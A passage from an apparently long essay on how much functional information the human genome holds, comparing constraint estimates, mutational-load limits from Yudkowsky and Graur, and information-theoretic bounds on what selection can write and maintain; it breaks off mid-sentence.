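Comparing only close relatives should reduce the effect of turnover. Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes*, aligned genomes from nearly half of all living primate species. They found 157 million letters, or 5.1 per cent of the human genome, in constrained elements, stretches that have changed slowly as a whole. In tests of individual letters, 3.1 per cent of the genome showed constraint among primates at an ordinary significance threshold, compared with 7.1 per cent among the 240 mammals.

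These percentages are lower mainly because primates have been diverging for only about 65 million years. Many neutral letters are still the same across species, which makes them hard to distinguish from constrained ones. Even so, 267,410 transcription factor binding sites, which are regulatory DNA, were constrained in primates but not in other placental mammals. Genes have changed much less. Of the 179,329 coding exons constrained in primates, about 99 per cent were also constrained in other mammals or vertebrates.

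Di and colleagues based their main estimate on differences among living people rather than between species. Selection keeps harmful mutations rare, so DNA with few variants, or with an unusually large share of rare ones, is probably under selection. They set aside DNA with little sign of activity in any cell type and fitted a distribution of selection coefficients to the remaining noncoding DNA, about 1,230 million letters, using nearby parts of the set-aside DNA as a neutral standard. They estimated that about 17 per cent of possible mutations in the remaining DNA were harmful, which they converted to 9.0 to 9.2 per cent of the noncoding genome. Their method had somewhat overestimated harm in simulations, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 7.7 per cent.

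The conversion treats those 1,230 million letters as 53 per cent of the genome, which is correct only if the genome has about 2.3 billion letters. That total probably leaves out DNA that is hard to sequence or align. Seventeen per cent of 1,230 million is about 210 million letters, or 52 MB. Applying 9 per cent to the full genome gives about 70 MB, but assumes that the missing DNA, much of it probably repeats, is as functional as the rest. Neither figure includes genes. Di and colleagues count about 30 million letters at which a mutation changes a protein, and about 76 per cent of such mutations are harmful, which adds about 6 MB.

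They counted a mutation as harmful if s was above one in 100,000, and roughly four-fifths of the harmful noncoding mutations had s below one in 1,000. The conventional long-term figure for humans is about 10,000 breeding individuals, or 20,000 genome copies. With N at 20,000, Ns is 0.2 at the cut-off, and by the formula above such a mutation would take over about 81 per cent as often as a neutral one. The 19 per cent shortfall would be very hard to detect by comparing species.

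The same data can be used to check turnover without relying on Rands and colleagues' extrapolation. About half of mutations are harmful in people at noncoding letters that are highly conserved in primates but not across mammals, compared with about 20 per cent at those highly conserved across mammals but not in primates. Sullivan and colleagues found a similar pattern in common variants that affect disease risk and other traits. Letters constrained in primates accounted for a disproportionate share of inherited differences between people, whether or not other mammals shared the constraint, while letters constrained only across mammals as a whole mattered much less.

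### The estimates in megabytes

Each storage figure in the table is a share of the genome multiplied by 775 MB. The figures count 2 bits for every constrained letter, although selection often allows more than one of the four letters at a position.

| Estimate | Data | Share of the genome | Storage at 2 bits per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rands and colleagues, functional in humans now | Indels between pairs of mammals, extrapolated | 8.2% (7.1–9.2%) | 64 MB (55–71 MB) |
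| Rands and colleagues, constrained in both human and mouse | Same | 2.2% | 17 MB |
| Huber and colleagues | Conservation scores from 36 mammals | about 5.5% | 43 MB |
| Christmas and colleagues, estimated minimum | 240 mammals | 10.7% | 83 MB |
| Christmas and colleagues, identified letters | Same, 5% false discovery rate | 3.26% | 25 MB |
| Kuderna and colleagues, constrained elements | 239 primates | 5.1% | 40 MB |
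| Di and colleagues, noncoding only | Variation among people | 7.7–9.2% of noncoding DNA | 59–71 MB, or 45–53 MB for the DNA examined |

The estimates in the table differ partly because they measure different things. The 17, 25 and 40 MB figures cover only letters that meet a particular standard of proof or stayed constrained in a particular group of species, and nobody offers them as totals for humans. Estimates of the human total range from 43 to 83 MB, a factor of about two.

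Huber and colleagues' total is the lowest. They divided noncoding DNA into letters that are neutral in all 36 mammals, letters under selection in all of them, and letters that have gained or lost their function in some lineages. A model with all three groups fitted the conservation scores better than one without turnover, and put 4.51 per cent of noncoding DNA under selection in humans. Coding DNA brings the total to about 5.5 per cent of the genome. They regard this as an underestimate. Their neutral standard was the set of positions in genes where any letter gives the same amino acid, but these positions differ 39 per cent less between humans and chimpanzees than the DNA between genes does. If the standard is itself partly constrained, other DNA has to change even more slowly to count as constrained. They also didn't count selection against indels, which Rands and colleagues' figure depends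 on.

Comparing more species can make constraint easier or harder to detect. Zoonomia's estimate of 10.7 per cent is about twice the minimum of 5 per cent that similar methods had given with far fewer mammals, because a lack of changes is easier to detect across more genomes. But in Huber and colleagues' simulations with turnover, the power to detect strongly selected letters in humans peaked at a moderate number of species and then fell, because the added species were increasingly ones in which the corresponding letter was under different selection.

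All of these methods can also miss DNA that changed recently because the change was useful. Christmas and colleagues found 312 regions that are highly constrained across mammals but have changed unusually fast in humans. Most are outside the coding parts of genes, and many are near genes involved in development and the nervous system. Regions like these could matter a great deal for what is distinctive about human motivation, but there are so few that they would add little to the estimate in megabytes.

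The constraint estimates are much lower than ENCODE's, but unlike 775 MB, they aren't strict upper bounds. Zoonomia's figure is explicitly a minimum, and Rands and colleagues' upper limit of 71 MB is valid only if their model of turnover is correct. About 85 MB is a reasonable working figure for the high end, but better evidence could raise it.

### Doubts raised in 2026

Measuring constraint requires knowing how often mutations occur, because a letter that rarely mutates will change slowly even if it does nothing. Ponting pointed out in 2023 that Zoonomia's methods didn't account for differences in mutation rate between large regions of the genome. In October 2026, Barroso and Ragsdale's *Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?* reported a problem at a finer scale. According to current maps, mutation rates are lower than the neutral background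 in noncoding elements identified by conservation, and higher in protein-coding genes.

They offer three explanations, which affect the estimates differently. If slowly mutating letters are being mistaken for constrained ones, the noncoding estimates are too high. If functional noncoding DNA really mutates less, the estimates are also too high, because some of its lack of change is due to a lower mutation rate instead of selection, though those letters would still matter. If the maps are wrong where selection has removed variants, the error would not affect comparisons between species, but it could make Di and colleagues' figure too low, since they used such a map to predict how many variants there should be. The higher mutation rate in genes would make some constraint there harder to detect, but genes are too small a part of the genome for this to change the total much.

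This problem affects the work of Rands and colleagues less, because they checked rare indels in living people, which selection has had little time to remove, and ruled out lower mutation rates in ENCODE's regulatory regions as the cause of the pattern they found. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, a language model trained on aligned genomes. GPN-Star is designed to correct for mutation directly by adjusting each prediction against sites that are almost certainly neutral.

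McHale and colleagues tested four scores that rate stretches of noncoding DNA by how little they vary among people. One of them, Gnocchi, compares the number of variants in each window of 1,000 letters, across 76,156 people, with the number that a neutral model predicts. The scores should average zero in neutral DNA, but in almost 700,000 supposedly neutral windows their averages varied with the local sequence. Where G and C were very common, Gnocchi overestimated constraint and another score, λs, underestimated it.

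Errors like these can push estimates up or down, but one source of bias does push them up. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes neutral variants near it on the same chromosome, so neutral DNA next to a gene can look constrained. None of the estimates in the table uses these four scores, but Di and colleagues faced the same difficulty and tried to deal with it by taking their neutral DNA from close to the DNA they were testing.

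The last doubt would raise the functional fraction. Saxena and Baer (2026), in *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, studied larger changes, mostly insertions and deletions of more than 30 letters, in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. They bred worms for about 240 generations from one randomly chosen parent per generation, which lets most mutations survive. Large changes made up about 7 per cent of the new mutations in these lines but under 3 per cent of the differences between wild worms and the reference strain. Selection in the wild had evidently removed many large changes, including many between genes. Some DNA may therefore tolerate a change to any single letter but not the loss of a whole stretch, and methods based on single letters would wrongly count it as neutral.

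This may matter less in humans. Exons take up about a third of the worm's genome, so a large deletion between genes has a good chance of hitting something important nearby. A harmful deletion also doesn't prove that every deleted letter had a function. Even if a lot of human DNA mattered only for its length, it would add little to the amount of inborn information, because specifying a length takes very few bits.

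## Limits from harmful mutations: Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes and Graur's 25 per cent

Constraint shows how many letters selection has protected. We can also calculate how many it could protect, given how often mutations occur and how many children people have. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky put the maximum at 100 million letters, or 25 MB. In 2017 Dan Graur, the critic of ENCODE, put it at a quarter of the genome, or 194 MB. A sound calculation would give a true upper limit, whereas estimates from constraint can rise as the evidence improves. But Yudkowsky soon withdrew his figure, and Graur's depends on comparing real people with a hypothetical person who has no harmful mutations, and no such person has ever existed.

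### One mutation, one death

Both calculations start from a result about mutational load, the loss of average fitness that recurring harmful mutations cause. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* (Bergen, 2015) traces this result to the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Hermann Muller.

In a population at equilibrium, selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones arise. It removes them when carriers die early or fail to reproduce, and both count as deaths here. A mutation that always kills is removed with its first carrier, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 passes through an average of 10,000 people before it causes a death. Each new harmful mutation therefore causes about one death, whether its effect is mild or severe.

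Suppose a mutation arises at rate u per copy of a letter and lowers its carrier's fitness by s. At equilibrium, the share of copies with the mutation is about u/s. Each such copy lowers fitness by s, so the average fitness loss per copy is (u/s) × s = u, and s cancels out. People have two copies of each letter, so the loss per person is 2u.

If mutations at different letters act independently, average fitness across the whole genome is

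e^(−U),

where U is the number of new harmful mutations per person and a person with no harmful mutations has a fitness of 1. Bergen cites an estimate of 2.2 for U in humans. Average fitness is then 0.11, which means that 89 per cent of children would die without reproducing and each woman would need about 18 children to keep the population stable. Women have never averaged anything like 18 children, so either U is much lower or the model is wrong.

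### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, measured selection in bits, an idea that came from a paper by R. P. Worden. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which is 3 bits. Yudkowsky took about 1 bit per generation as typical of mammals, as when a couple has four children and two survive. Cells miscopy about one letter in 100 million per generation. If 1 bit of selection can offset one error, then

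1 ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ letters

10⁸ letters × 2 bits = 200 million bits, or 25 MB.

The bit in the first line measures how many children die, while the bits in the second line measure storage. Dividing the 1 bit of selection by the error rate gives a number of letters only if that bit removes exactly one mutation. Yudkowsky justified this assumption with "one mutation, one death".

The result seemed to fit biologists' findings. The Human Genome Project had counted only about 25,000 genes. At an average of 400 amino acids each, they take up about 30 million letters, which leaves 70 million for regulatory DNA.

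In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky also applied the 25 MB figure to the brain. He accepted that an adult brain contains far more, because its billions of neurons take in information from experience, but argued that its "core learning algorithms must still in principle be specifiable in 25 megabytes". Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied that if this was true, either it should be easier than people expect for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or 25 MB is enough for almost anything.

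That inference doesn't depend on the exact figure. Whatever the genome specifies about learning has to fit in the genome, so the same argument would work with a limit of 85 MB or 775 MB, though its conclusion would be weaker.

### Bits that selection chose and letters that matter

Aaronson had first objected that the number of bits selection chooses can differ greatly from the number of DNA letters that matter. He compared evolution to a programmer whose code mostly appears at random or follows automatically from earlier code. The programmer can choose at most K bits, but the finished program might still contain far more than K useful bits.

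Yudkowsky agreed that this happens in genomes. For example, a gene may be duplicated by accident and one copy may then change slightly, leaving two working genes that do different jobs. Selection favoured only the few changes, but both genes now matter. He explained that his limit came from the need to maintain them. Copying errors occur in both genes at the same rate, and selection has to preserve every letter that matters, wherever it came from.

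Aaronson accepted this and called it a much stronger argument than the one he had attacked. The one loophole he still saw was that a genome could contain an error-correcting code, with enough redundancy for cells to reconstruct damaged letters from intact ones. He thought this unlikely in real organisms, since changing a single letter can have terrible effects.

A limit from harmful mutations applies to how many letters of DNA a genome can keep in working order. It doesn't measure how much information selection has contributed to those letters, which could be a good deal less.

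Another commenter, Tom McCabe, raised the related problem that some mutations in genes have no effect, because several triplets stand for the same amino acid. If 27 per cent of mutations did nothing, the same amount of selection could protect about 137 million letters instead of 100 million. Yudkowsky replied that this would not let the genome store any more information. The arithmetic supports this, since a triplet carries at most 4.4 bits, or 1.46 bits per letter, so 137 million letters still hold at most about 25 MB.

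Aaronson also pointed out that the argument could be tested, since it implied that no organism should have more than 25 MB of functional DNA. Estimates based on constraint are now roughly 40 to 85 MB for humans, but they include many letters at which only some changes do harm. Graur later estimated that about 40 per cent of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. If so, the 253 million letters that Rands and colleagues counted as functional have about as many harmful mutations as 101 million letters at which every change does harm. Yudkowsky's figure of 100 million was not far off, although the reasoning behind it was wrong.

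### The simulations

To check his argument, Yudkowsky wrote a short computer program that simulated a population. Parents mated at random, and each pair had four children. Each child received a random mixture of its parents' letters, and the better half of the children survived. With a 10 per cent chance of mutation at each letter, the population should, by his argument, have been able to maintain 10 letters, but it maintained about 20.

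Wei Dai, a programmer who had joined the discussion, rewrote the simulation to run faster and tried mutation rates from 3 to 14 per cent, with 1,000 individuals of 1,000 letters each. The number of letters that the population could maintain varied with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the number, whereas under Yudkowsky's formula it would only have doubled. At a mutation rate of 0.5 per cent, the formula gave a limit of 200 letters, but the population kept 947 of its 1,000 correct. Wei Dai concluded that this argument gave no reason to think that most human DNA is junk.

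A later commenter removed sex from the program and found that it had made the difference. Without sex, the population maintained 6 letters at a mutation rate of 10 per cent, 12 or 13 at 5 per cent, and 27 at 2.5 per cent. These results are close to the limits given by a formula that a commenter called Fly had derived for lethal mutations in dividing bacteria. The limit is the natural logarithm of the number of offspring, divided by the mutation rate, which gives 7, 14 and 28 letters for two offspring per parent.

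Yudkowsky added a warning to the post in which he withdrew his own 25 MB calculation. He did not withdraw the older view that evolution has some limit on complexity. He told readers to support that view by citing the low gene count and the biologist George Williams, who had argued for it in 1966.

### Why one death can remove many mutations

A summary of the discussion on LessWrong explains the error. Even if each mutation leads to one death, a death can remove more than one mutation, because individuals who carry many harmful mutations are the most likely to die.

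Suppose the average person carries 100 harmful mutations. Sex shuffles them, so some children inherit more than others. If each mutation is inherited independently, the standard deviation is about √100, or 10. The half of the children with the fewest mutations then carry about 92 on average, and the other half about 108. If only the half with the fewest reproduce, the average falls by 8. The population can therefore receive 8 new harmful mutations per person in every generation without the average rising, although only half its children die. Under "one mutation, one death", it could receive only about one per person.

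More generally, if the average is N, removing the worse half lowers it by roughly √N. Consider a genome of G letters in which a small share x are in a harmful state, so that N = xG. If the mutation rate per letter is m, each generation adds mG new mutations. Additions and removals balance when

mG ≈ √(xG), or G ≈ x ÷ m².

The limit therefore depends on the inverse square of the mutation rate, as in Wei Dai's simulations. With m at one in 100 million and x at 1 per cent, G is 10¹⁴ letters, more than 30,000 times the human genome's length. Even if every letter of the human genome mattered, each person would receive only about 62 new harmful mutations. By this rough argument, the population would settle at an average of about 6,000 harmful mutations per person, or one for every million letters in the two chromosome sets.

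Organisms that reproduce without sex can't do this. Their offspring inherit all of the parent's mutations, so once the least damaged lineage has acquired a new mutation, its descendants lose it only if another mutation happens to reverse it. With sex, some children have fewer harmful mutations than either parent.

However, the inverse-square result needs strong assumptions. Mating has to be random, and everyone in the fitter half of the population has to reproduce while nobody else does, which biologists call truncation selection. In real populations, accidents, famine and infection kill many people who have few harmful mutations.

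Truncation selection is an extreme case of synergistic epistasis, in which mutations do more damage together than their separate effects would predict. According to Bergen, experiments have generally found it to be weak or absent. But they looked for a particular curve on a logarithmic scale, and Bergen shows that a simpler form of synergy could escape notice. If each mutation subtracts a fixed amount from fitness, instead of a fixed proportion of what remains, the load is

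U ÷ (U + 1).

With U at 2.2, the load falls from 89 to 69 per cent, and the number of children each woman needs falls from 18 to about 6. Data from fruit flies fit this model as well as they fit the usual one.

Human genomes also provide some evidence on whether harmful mutations compound one another. If they do, people who carry unusually many should be scarcer than chance predicts, so the number per person should vary less. Sohail, Vakhrusheva and colleagues reported this pattern in both species in *Negative selection in humans and fruit flies involves synergistic epistasis*. Graur objected that for mutations that disable a gene, the variance was only slightly low, at 93 per cent of what chance predicts, and that these made up just 3 per cent of the mutations in the Dutch sample. Mutations that merely change an amino acid made up about 65 per cent, and their variance was more than twice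 the expected value, the opposite of the predicted pattern. That higher variance isn't decisive either, because differences in ancestry can also increase it.

Real selection is probably somewhere between the two models. Yudkowsky's limit still holds approximately for organisms without sex, and a similar one holds for mutations that always kill the carrier, since shuffling genes can't help a carrier that dies before it reproduces. 25 MB is not an upper limit for the human genome, but as LessWrong's summary notes, the calculation's failure doesn't show that the genome contains more.

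### Graur's limit from human fertility

Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, used the same premise but replaced the bit of selection with data on births. He counted a stretch of DNA as functional if at least one possible mutation in it would be harmful. If n is the number of functional letters in one chromosome set and μ is the rate of harmful mutation per letter, average fitness is (1 − 2μ)ⁿ. To keep the population stable, each person must then have

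F = 1 ÷ (1 − 2μ)ⁿ ≈ e^(2nμ)

children on average, or 2F per couple.

For μ, Graur multiplied the overall mutation rate by the share of mutations in functional DNA that are harmful. Published estimates of the mutation rate ranged from 1.0 to 2.5 per 100 million letters per generation. He took the harmful share from protein-coding genes and considered three values:

- 4 per cent, if the only harmful mutations are those that cut a protein short
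- 40 per cent, his best estimate, if about half of the mutations that change an amino acid are harmful as well
- 76 per cent, if every mutation that alters a protein is harmful

The lowest possible μ is therefore 4 per cent of 1.0 per 100 million, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. He cited evidence that couples have needed from about 2.1 to 3.5 children to replace themselves, and treated fertility values (F) above 1.8 as unrealistic.

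Graur takes the genome to be 3.057 billion letters per set, so a functional fraction of 25 per cent is 764 million letters. At the lowest value of μ, 2nμ is then 0.61 and F is 1.84, or 3.7 children per couple, which is about the most that Graur would allow. With the same μ, ENCODE's 80 per cent makes F about 7, or 14 children per couple. In the University of Houston's announcement of the work, *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, Kever quotes Graur's figure of 15 children per couple and his estimate that the functional fraction is probably 10 to 15 per cent.

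Graur's *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* exists in two versions with different limits. The PubMed abstract says that the functional fraction "cannot exceed 25%, and is probably considerably lower". A typeset copy puts the maximum at 15 per cent and says that a functional fraction of 80 per cent would require 102 children per couple. The difference comes mainly from double counting. The typeset version sets n to the number of functional letters in both chromosome sets, although the 2 in the formula already accounts for the second set. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) called this an error in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. Correcting it brings the limit back to about 25 per cent, so that is the figure to assess.

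### The problem with 25 per cent

Graur's limit is as high as 25 per cent only because he used the lowest value of μ, which assumes that swapping one amino acid for another is never harmful. He did this to be generous to ENCODE. His best estimate of the share of mutations that are harmful is ten times higher, which lowers the limit from about 24 per cent to 2.4 per cent in the same formula. Protein-coding DNA alone takes up about 1 per cent of the genome, and the constrained DNA that mammals share takes up far more than 2.4 per cent.

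Graur wrote that if more than a fifth of mutations in functional DNA were harmful, his limit on the functional share of the genome would be under 2 per cent, "which is clearly false". He concluded that the harmful share must be very small. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that his model is wrong, because there is direct evidence that the harmful share is large. Graur himself cited data showing that about half of amino acid changes are harmful, and Di and colleagues have since estimated that about 76 per cent of mutations that change a protein are harmful.

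Allowing for larger families doesn't solve this, since the limit rises only with the logarithm of F. If couples could average eight children instead of 3.6, the limit would rise to about 57 per cent at the lowest value of μ, but only to 5.7 per cent at Graur's best estimate. Changing the uncertain value of μ within Graur's range therefore moves the limit from well below the estimates from constraint to well above them.

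*The Case for Junk DNA* describes an older and simpler version of the argument, which starts from the traditional view that a population can tolerate about one new harmful mutation per person per generation. Since people are born with roughly 100 new mutations, only about 1 per cent of the genome could then need its exact sequence. According to the same paper, in later models a population can survive several slightly harmful mutations per person, and estimates that humans receive 2.1 to 10 of them would raise the limit to about 10 per cent. But the 2.1 was calculated from the amount of constraint in the genome, so a limit based on it isn't an independent check on constraint.

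### The fittest person who could exist

The model depends on F, which measures how much fitter a person with no harmful mutations would be than the average person. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argued that F is irrelevant to a real population, because nobody without harmful mutations will ever be born. In their view, the relevant comparison is between the average person and the fittest person likely to exist.

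They took 5 × 10⁻⁹ as the rate of harmful mutation per functional letter, again assuming that 40 per cent of mutations are harmful. Their s is the loss of fitness from a mutation on both copies of a chromosome, and a mutation on only one copy causes half that loss. For a functional fraction of 10 per cent and s of 0.01, their calculation goes as follows.

1. One chromosome set has 3.2 billion letters by their count, so 320 million are functional. Each person receives 2 × 320 million × 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.2 new harmful mutations.
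2. A person with no harmful mutations at all would be about e^3.2 times as fit as the average. Their table gives 24.45. On Graur's reading, each couple would need about 49 children.
3. Each mutation costs 0.005, so selection removes it slowly, and mutations build up until the average person carries 3.2 ÷ 0.005 = 640.
4. The chance of carrying none is e^(−640), or about 1 in 10²⁷⁸.
5. The standard deviation is √640, or about 25. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues put the fittest person in a population of a billion five standard deviations from the average, with about 126 fewer mutations than usual. That person still carries more than 500.
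6. The fitness advantage is e^(126 × 0.005), or 1.88.

The required fitness therefore falls from 24.45 to 1.88. In a stable population, where the average person has two children who survive to reproduce, the fittest person would have fewer than four. (The best of a billion people should be nearer six standard deviations from the average than five, which would raise 1.88 to about 2.1 and make no difference to the argument.)

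If u is the rate of harmful mutation per functional letter, the general formula is e^(5√(nus)). Unlike the traditional load, it depends on how harmful the mutations are.

| Functional fraction | Person with no harmful mutations | Fittest person likely to exist, s = 0.01 | s = 0.001 | s = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.45 | 1.88 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 2.72 | 1.37 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 8.9 million | 4.11 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
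| 100% | 79 trillion | 7.39 | 1.88 | 1.22 |

Their table does not include ENCODE's 80 per cent, but the formula gives about 6 for s of 0.01 and 1.8 for s of 0.001. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues concluded that mutational load is unlikely to set a low limit on the functional fraction. They took no position on the true fraction, said that it might well be low, and considered many of the criticisms of ENCODE well founded. According to a forum discussion, *Limits on functional fraction of human genome?*, Graur was one of the paper's two reviewers and approved it without revision.

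Their answer works best if selection acts on relative fitness, meaning that people succeed or fail according to how they compare with their competitors. If there is food for only half the children in a population, half will die whether the average child carries 6 harmful mutations or 600, and the mutations affect only which children die. In *A resolution of the mutation load paradox in humans*, Lesecque, Keightley and Eyre-Walker found that a species under this kind of selection could tolerate tens or even hundreds of new harmful mutations per person in each generation. By Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' figures, a fully functional human genome would produce about 32 per person. But nobody knows how much of human selection is relative, and Bergen points out that some mutations stop an embryo from developing no matter how fit its competitors are.

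### How harmful is the average mutation?

Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, agreed that the comparison should be with people who exist, but thought that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' reply had underestimated the load. Studies of human variation suggest that a harmful mutation on one chromosome lowers fitness by 0.009 to 0.029 on average, whereas the highest value in the reply's table corresponds to 0.005. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues had also ignored that neighbouring mutations tend to be inherited together, which makes harmful ones harder to remove.

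If each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 0.009, the formula gives 2.3 for a functional fraction of 10 per cent, which is still easy to achieve. For 80 per cent it gives 11, so the fittest person would have about 22 surviving children. Bergen cites a suggestion that women in the human lineage could have had at most about 11. If mutations throughout the genome were this harmful, mutational load would be strong evidence against ENCODE's figure.

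But the 0.009 comes from mutations that change proteins. Most DNA doesn't code for protein, and Di and colleagues found that roughly four-fifths of harmful noncoding mutations have selection coefficients below one in 1,000. If the average harmful mutation is that mild, a genome that is 80 per cent functional requires a fitness of only about 1.8. So mutational load could permit a mostly functional genome, but only if most of its letters have very little effect on fitness.

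Matheson and colleagues also tested whether a population has to remove every harmful mutation to survive. They simulated 20,000 people who each received two new harmful mutations on average, along with much rarer beneficial ones. Over 200,000 generations in one typical run, 56,255 harmful mutations spread to the entire population, each lowering fitness by an average of about 0.004 per cent. Another 6,387 beneficial mutations also spread to everyone, and their average effect was about a hundred times larger, which more than made up for the damage. The population survived and kept adapting, even though many mildly harmful mutations never caused the death that the traditional argument requires for each one.

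Graur's 25 per cent therefore holds only if survival depends on a person's absolute number of mutations, mutations act independently, and nearly all changes to functional DNA are harmless. Even if all three were true, the limit would be 194 MB, more than twice the 85 MB at the high end of the estimates from constraint.

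## How many bits selection can write and keep

Estimates from constraint and limits from harmful mutations both count letters. Converting those letters to megabytes at 2 bits each assumes that selection has completely fixed every functional letter. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures genetic information in bits, as how far selection has moved a species' genome from what mutation and chance alone would have produced. By this measure, a functional letter can hold much less than 2 bits, and DNA with no detectable constraint can hold some information too.

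### Measuring selection in bits

Imagine that evolution runs many times from the same starting point, sometimes with selection and sometimes without. Each set of runs gives a distribution of possible genomes. If a genome g has probability ψ(g) with selection and φ(g) without it, the genetic information is

D = Σ ψ(g) log₂ [ψ(g) ÷ φ(g)] bits,

where the sum covers all possible genomes. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if selection makes no difference, and it grows as selection concentrates the outcomes on genomes that would rarely arise by chance.

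In the simplest case, a genome has l letters and selection requires one particular letter at n positions. Without selection, all 4^l genomes are equally likely. With selection, only 4^(l−n) remain, so each is 4ⁿ times as probable as before, and D is log₂ 4ⁿ, or 2n bits. The other letters add nothing to D, because they would probably come out differently if evolution ran again.

If selection accepts a fraction p of all sequences and treats them all equally, D becomes −log₂ p, the same rule that gave 0.7 bits for weak yeast promoters. D also covers letters that selection favours but does not require. If a position has two possible versions that would be equally common without selection, and selection makes the better one turn up 67 per cent of the time, that position holds about 0.09 bits.

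D leaves out differences that did not affect fitness. Suppose two courtship displays would have worked equally well for a species of bird, and chance decided which one it inherited. A description of the bird needs 1 bit to say which display it performs, but that bit does not count toward D. Some features of human motivation may have a similar origin, so selection could have put less information into human drives than is needed to describe them.

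### Populations, genomes and traits

Hledík and colleagues apply the same formula to a whole population (how common each genome is), to one genome drawn at random from it, and to a trait of the individual with that genome. They prove that

D(population) ≥ D(genome) ≥ D(trait).

*Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) gives an example of a population of 40 individuals, each carrying one of two versions of a gene. One version raises fitness by 5 per cent, and mutation converts each version into the other. At equilibrium, selection contributes 0.8 bits at the population level but only 0.4 bits at the genome level. The population figure is higher because selection also makes the population less varied, which can't be seen in a single genome.

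Inborn information should be measured in a single genome. The computer scientist Chris Watkins, in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), illustrates this with a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. Over many generations, she chooses which flies reproduce, and then she releases them. Her friend Bob catches one, reads its genome and decodes the message. If Bob could catch many flies, Alice could encode the message in the mixture of flies within a single generation. Watkins allows him only one because every member of a species has to carry the information for building its own body.

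A trait can't hold more of the information written by selection than the genome does, because selection changes inherited traits only by changing which genomes are common. A trait often holds less, because different genomes may produce the same trait and selection may have favoured a genome for reasons unrelated to that trait. The same limit applies to a person's whole set of innate drives, which can hold at most as much of this information as the genome.

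### How fast selection can add information

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. He found that it accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. He estimated that, at a standard rate, animals had gained roughly 10⁸ bits (12.5 MB) in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, or about a fifth of a bit per year.

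R. P. Worden proposed a similarly strict limit in 1995, usually a small fraction of a bit per generation. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, or 280,000 generations at 25 years each. Even at a full bit per generation, selection could have added only 35 kilobytes of information to the human lineage since then, for body and mind together.

Hledík and colleagues prove a much looser limit. In one generation, the information in a population can rise by at most

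kN⟨C⟩ bits,

where N is the population size and k is 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents, or 1 if each child has a single parent. C is the cost of selection, and ⟨C⟩ is its expected value. If a share x of the population has a given genome, and w is the fitness of that genome divided by the population's average, then C is the sum of x × w × log₂ w over all genomes. For example, if half the population has twice the average fitness and the other half leaves no offspring, C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

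The limit is proportional to N because selection influences every choice of a parent, and each generation involves kN such choices. C measures how far one choice departs from chance. With 10,000 people, two parents per child and C equal to 1 bit, the limit is 20,000 bits per generation.

A population can approach the limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Suppose a new mutation appears in one of 100 individuals. By chance alone, it would have a 1 per cent probability of spreading to everyone. Selection could guarantee the spread by letting only that individual reproduce. This gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, but also requires 6.6 bits of selection, so the population gains 1 bit per bit of selection. Very weak selection can gain up to 100 bits per bit of selection in the same population. Strong selection is less efficient because it controls how the mutation spreads as well as whether it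 does, forcing it to spread in one generation when it could have taken a hundred. Hledík and colleagues say Kimura's and Worden's limits were so strict because their calculations left out chance.

Hledík identifies an error in Worden's argument. Worden measured information as the distance from a population in which every possible genome is equally common, and claimed that his limit also held for finite populations. But 17 letters of DNA have 17 billion possible sequences, more than there are people alive, so no real population could start in that state. Chance also makes a finite population more uniform, which raises Worden's measure even without selection. D avoids this problem because the neutral distribution includes the same chance effects. According to Hledík, Worden's limit does hold when there are no chance effects and no recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes that comes with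 sex.

To show how loose the new limit is, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000, two parents per child and a cost of only 0.03 bits. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits (75 MB) in a million generations. They think a gain this large is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and therefore had a high cost, and changes in its direction could have undone earlier gains. On the same assumptions, the limit for the 280,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees is about 21 MB, 600 times the 35 kilobytes above. So the speed of evolution is little reason to think that inborn differences between human and chimpanzee motivation must be small.

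### How much selection can maintain

Mutation keeps erasing the information that selection has added to the genome. Hledík and colleagues could not prove a general limit on how much information a population can maintain, but they worked out two extreme cases for a locus (a position in the genome) with two versions. In both cases, μ is the mutation rate and s is the fitness difference between the versions.

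If selection is strong, with Ns far above 1, it removes harmful mutations as soon as they arise. The locus then holds its full 1 bit, and the population can maintain about

ln 2 ÷ μ bits per unit of cost.

At one mutation per 100 million letters, this is 69 million bits, or about 9 MB, for a cost of 1 bit per generation. It scales with 1/μ, as does Yudkowsky's 25 MB estimate.

If selection is weak, with Ns far below 1, it only tilts the odds. When mutations are also rare, the better version has a probability of about ½ + Ns/2 instead of ½, and

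- the locus holds about (Ns)² ÷ (2 ln 2) bits
- the cost is about Nμs² ÷ (2 ln 2)

Dividing the information by the cost gives N/μ. A more exact calculation, which allows for more frequent mutation, gives

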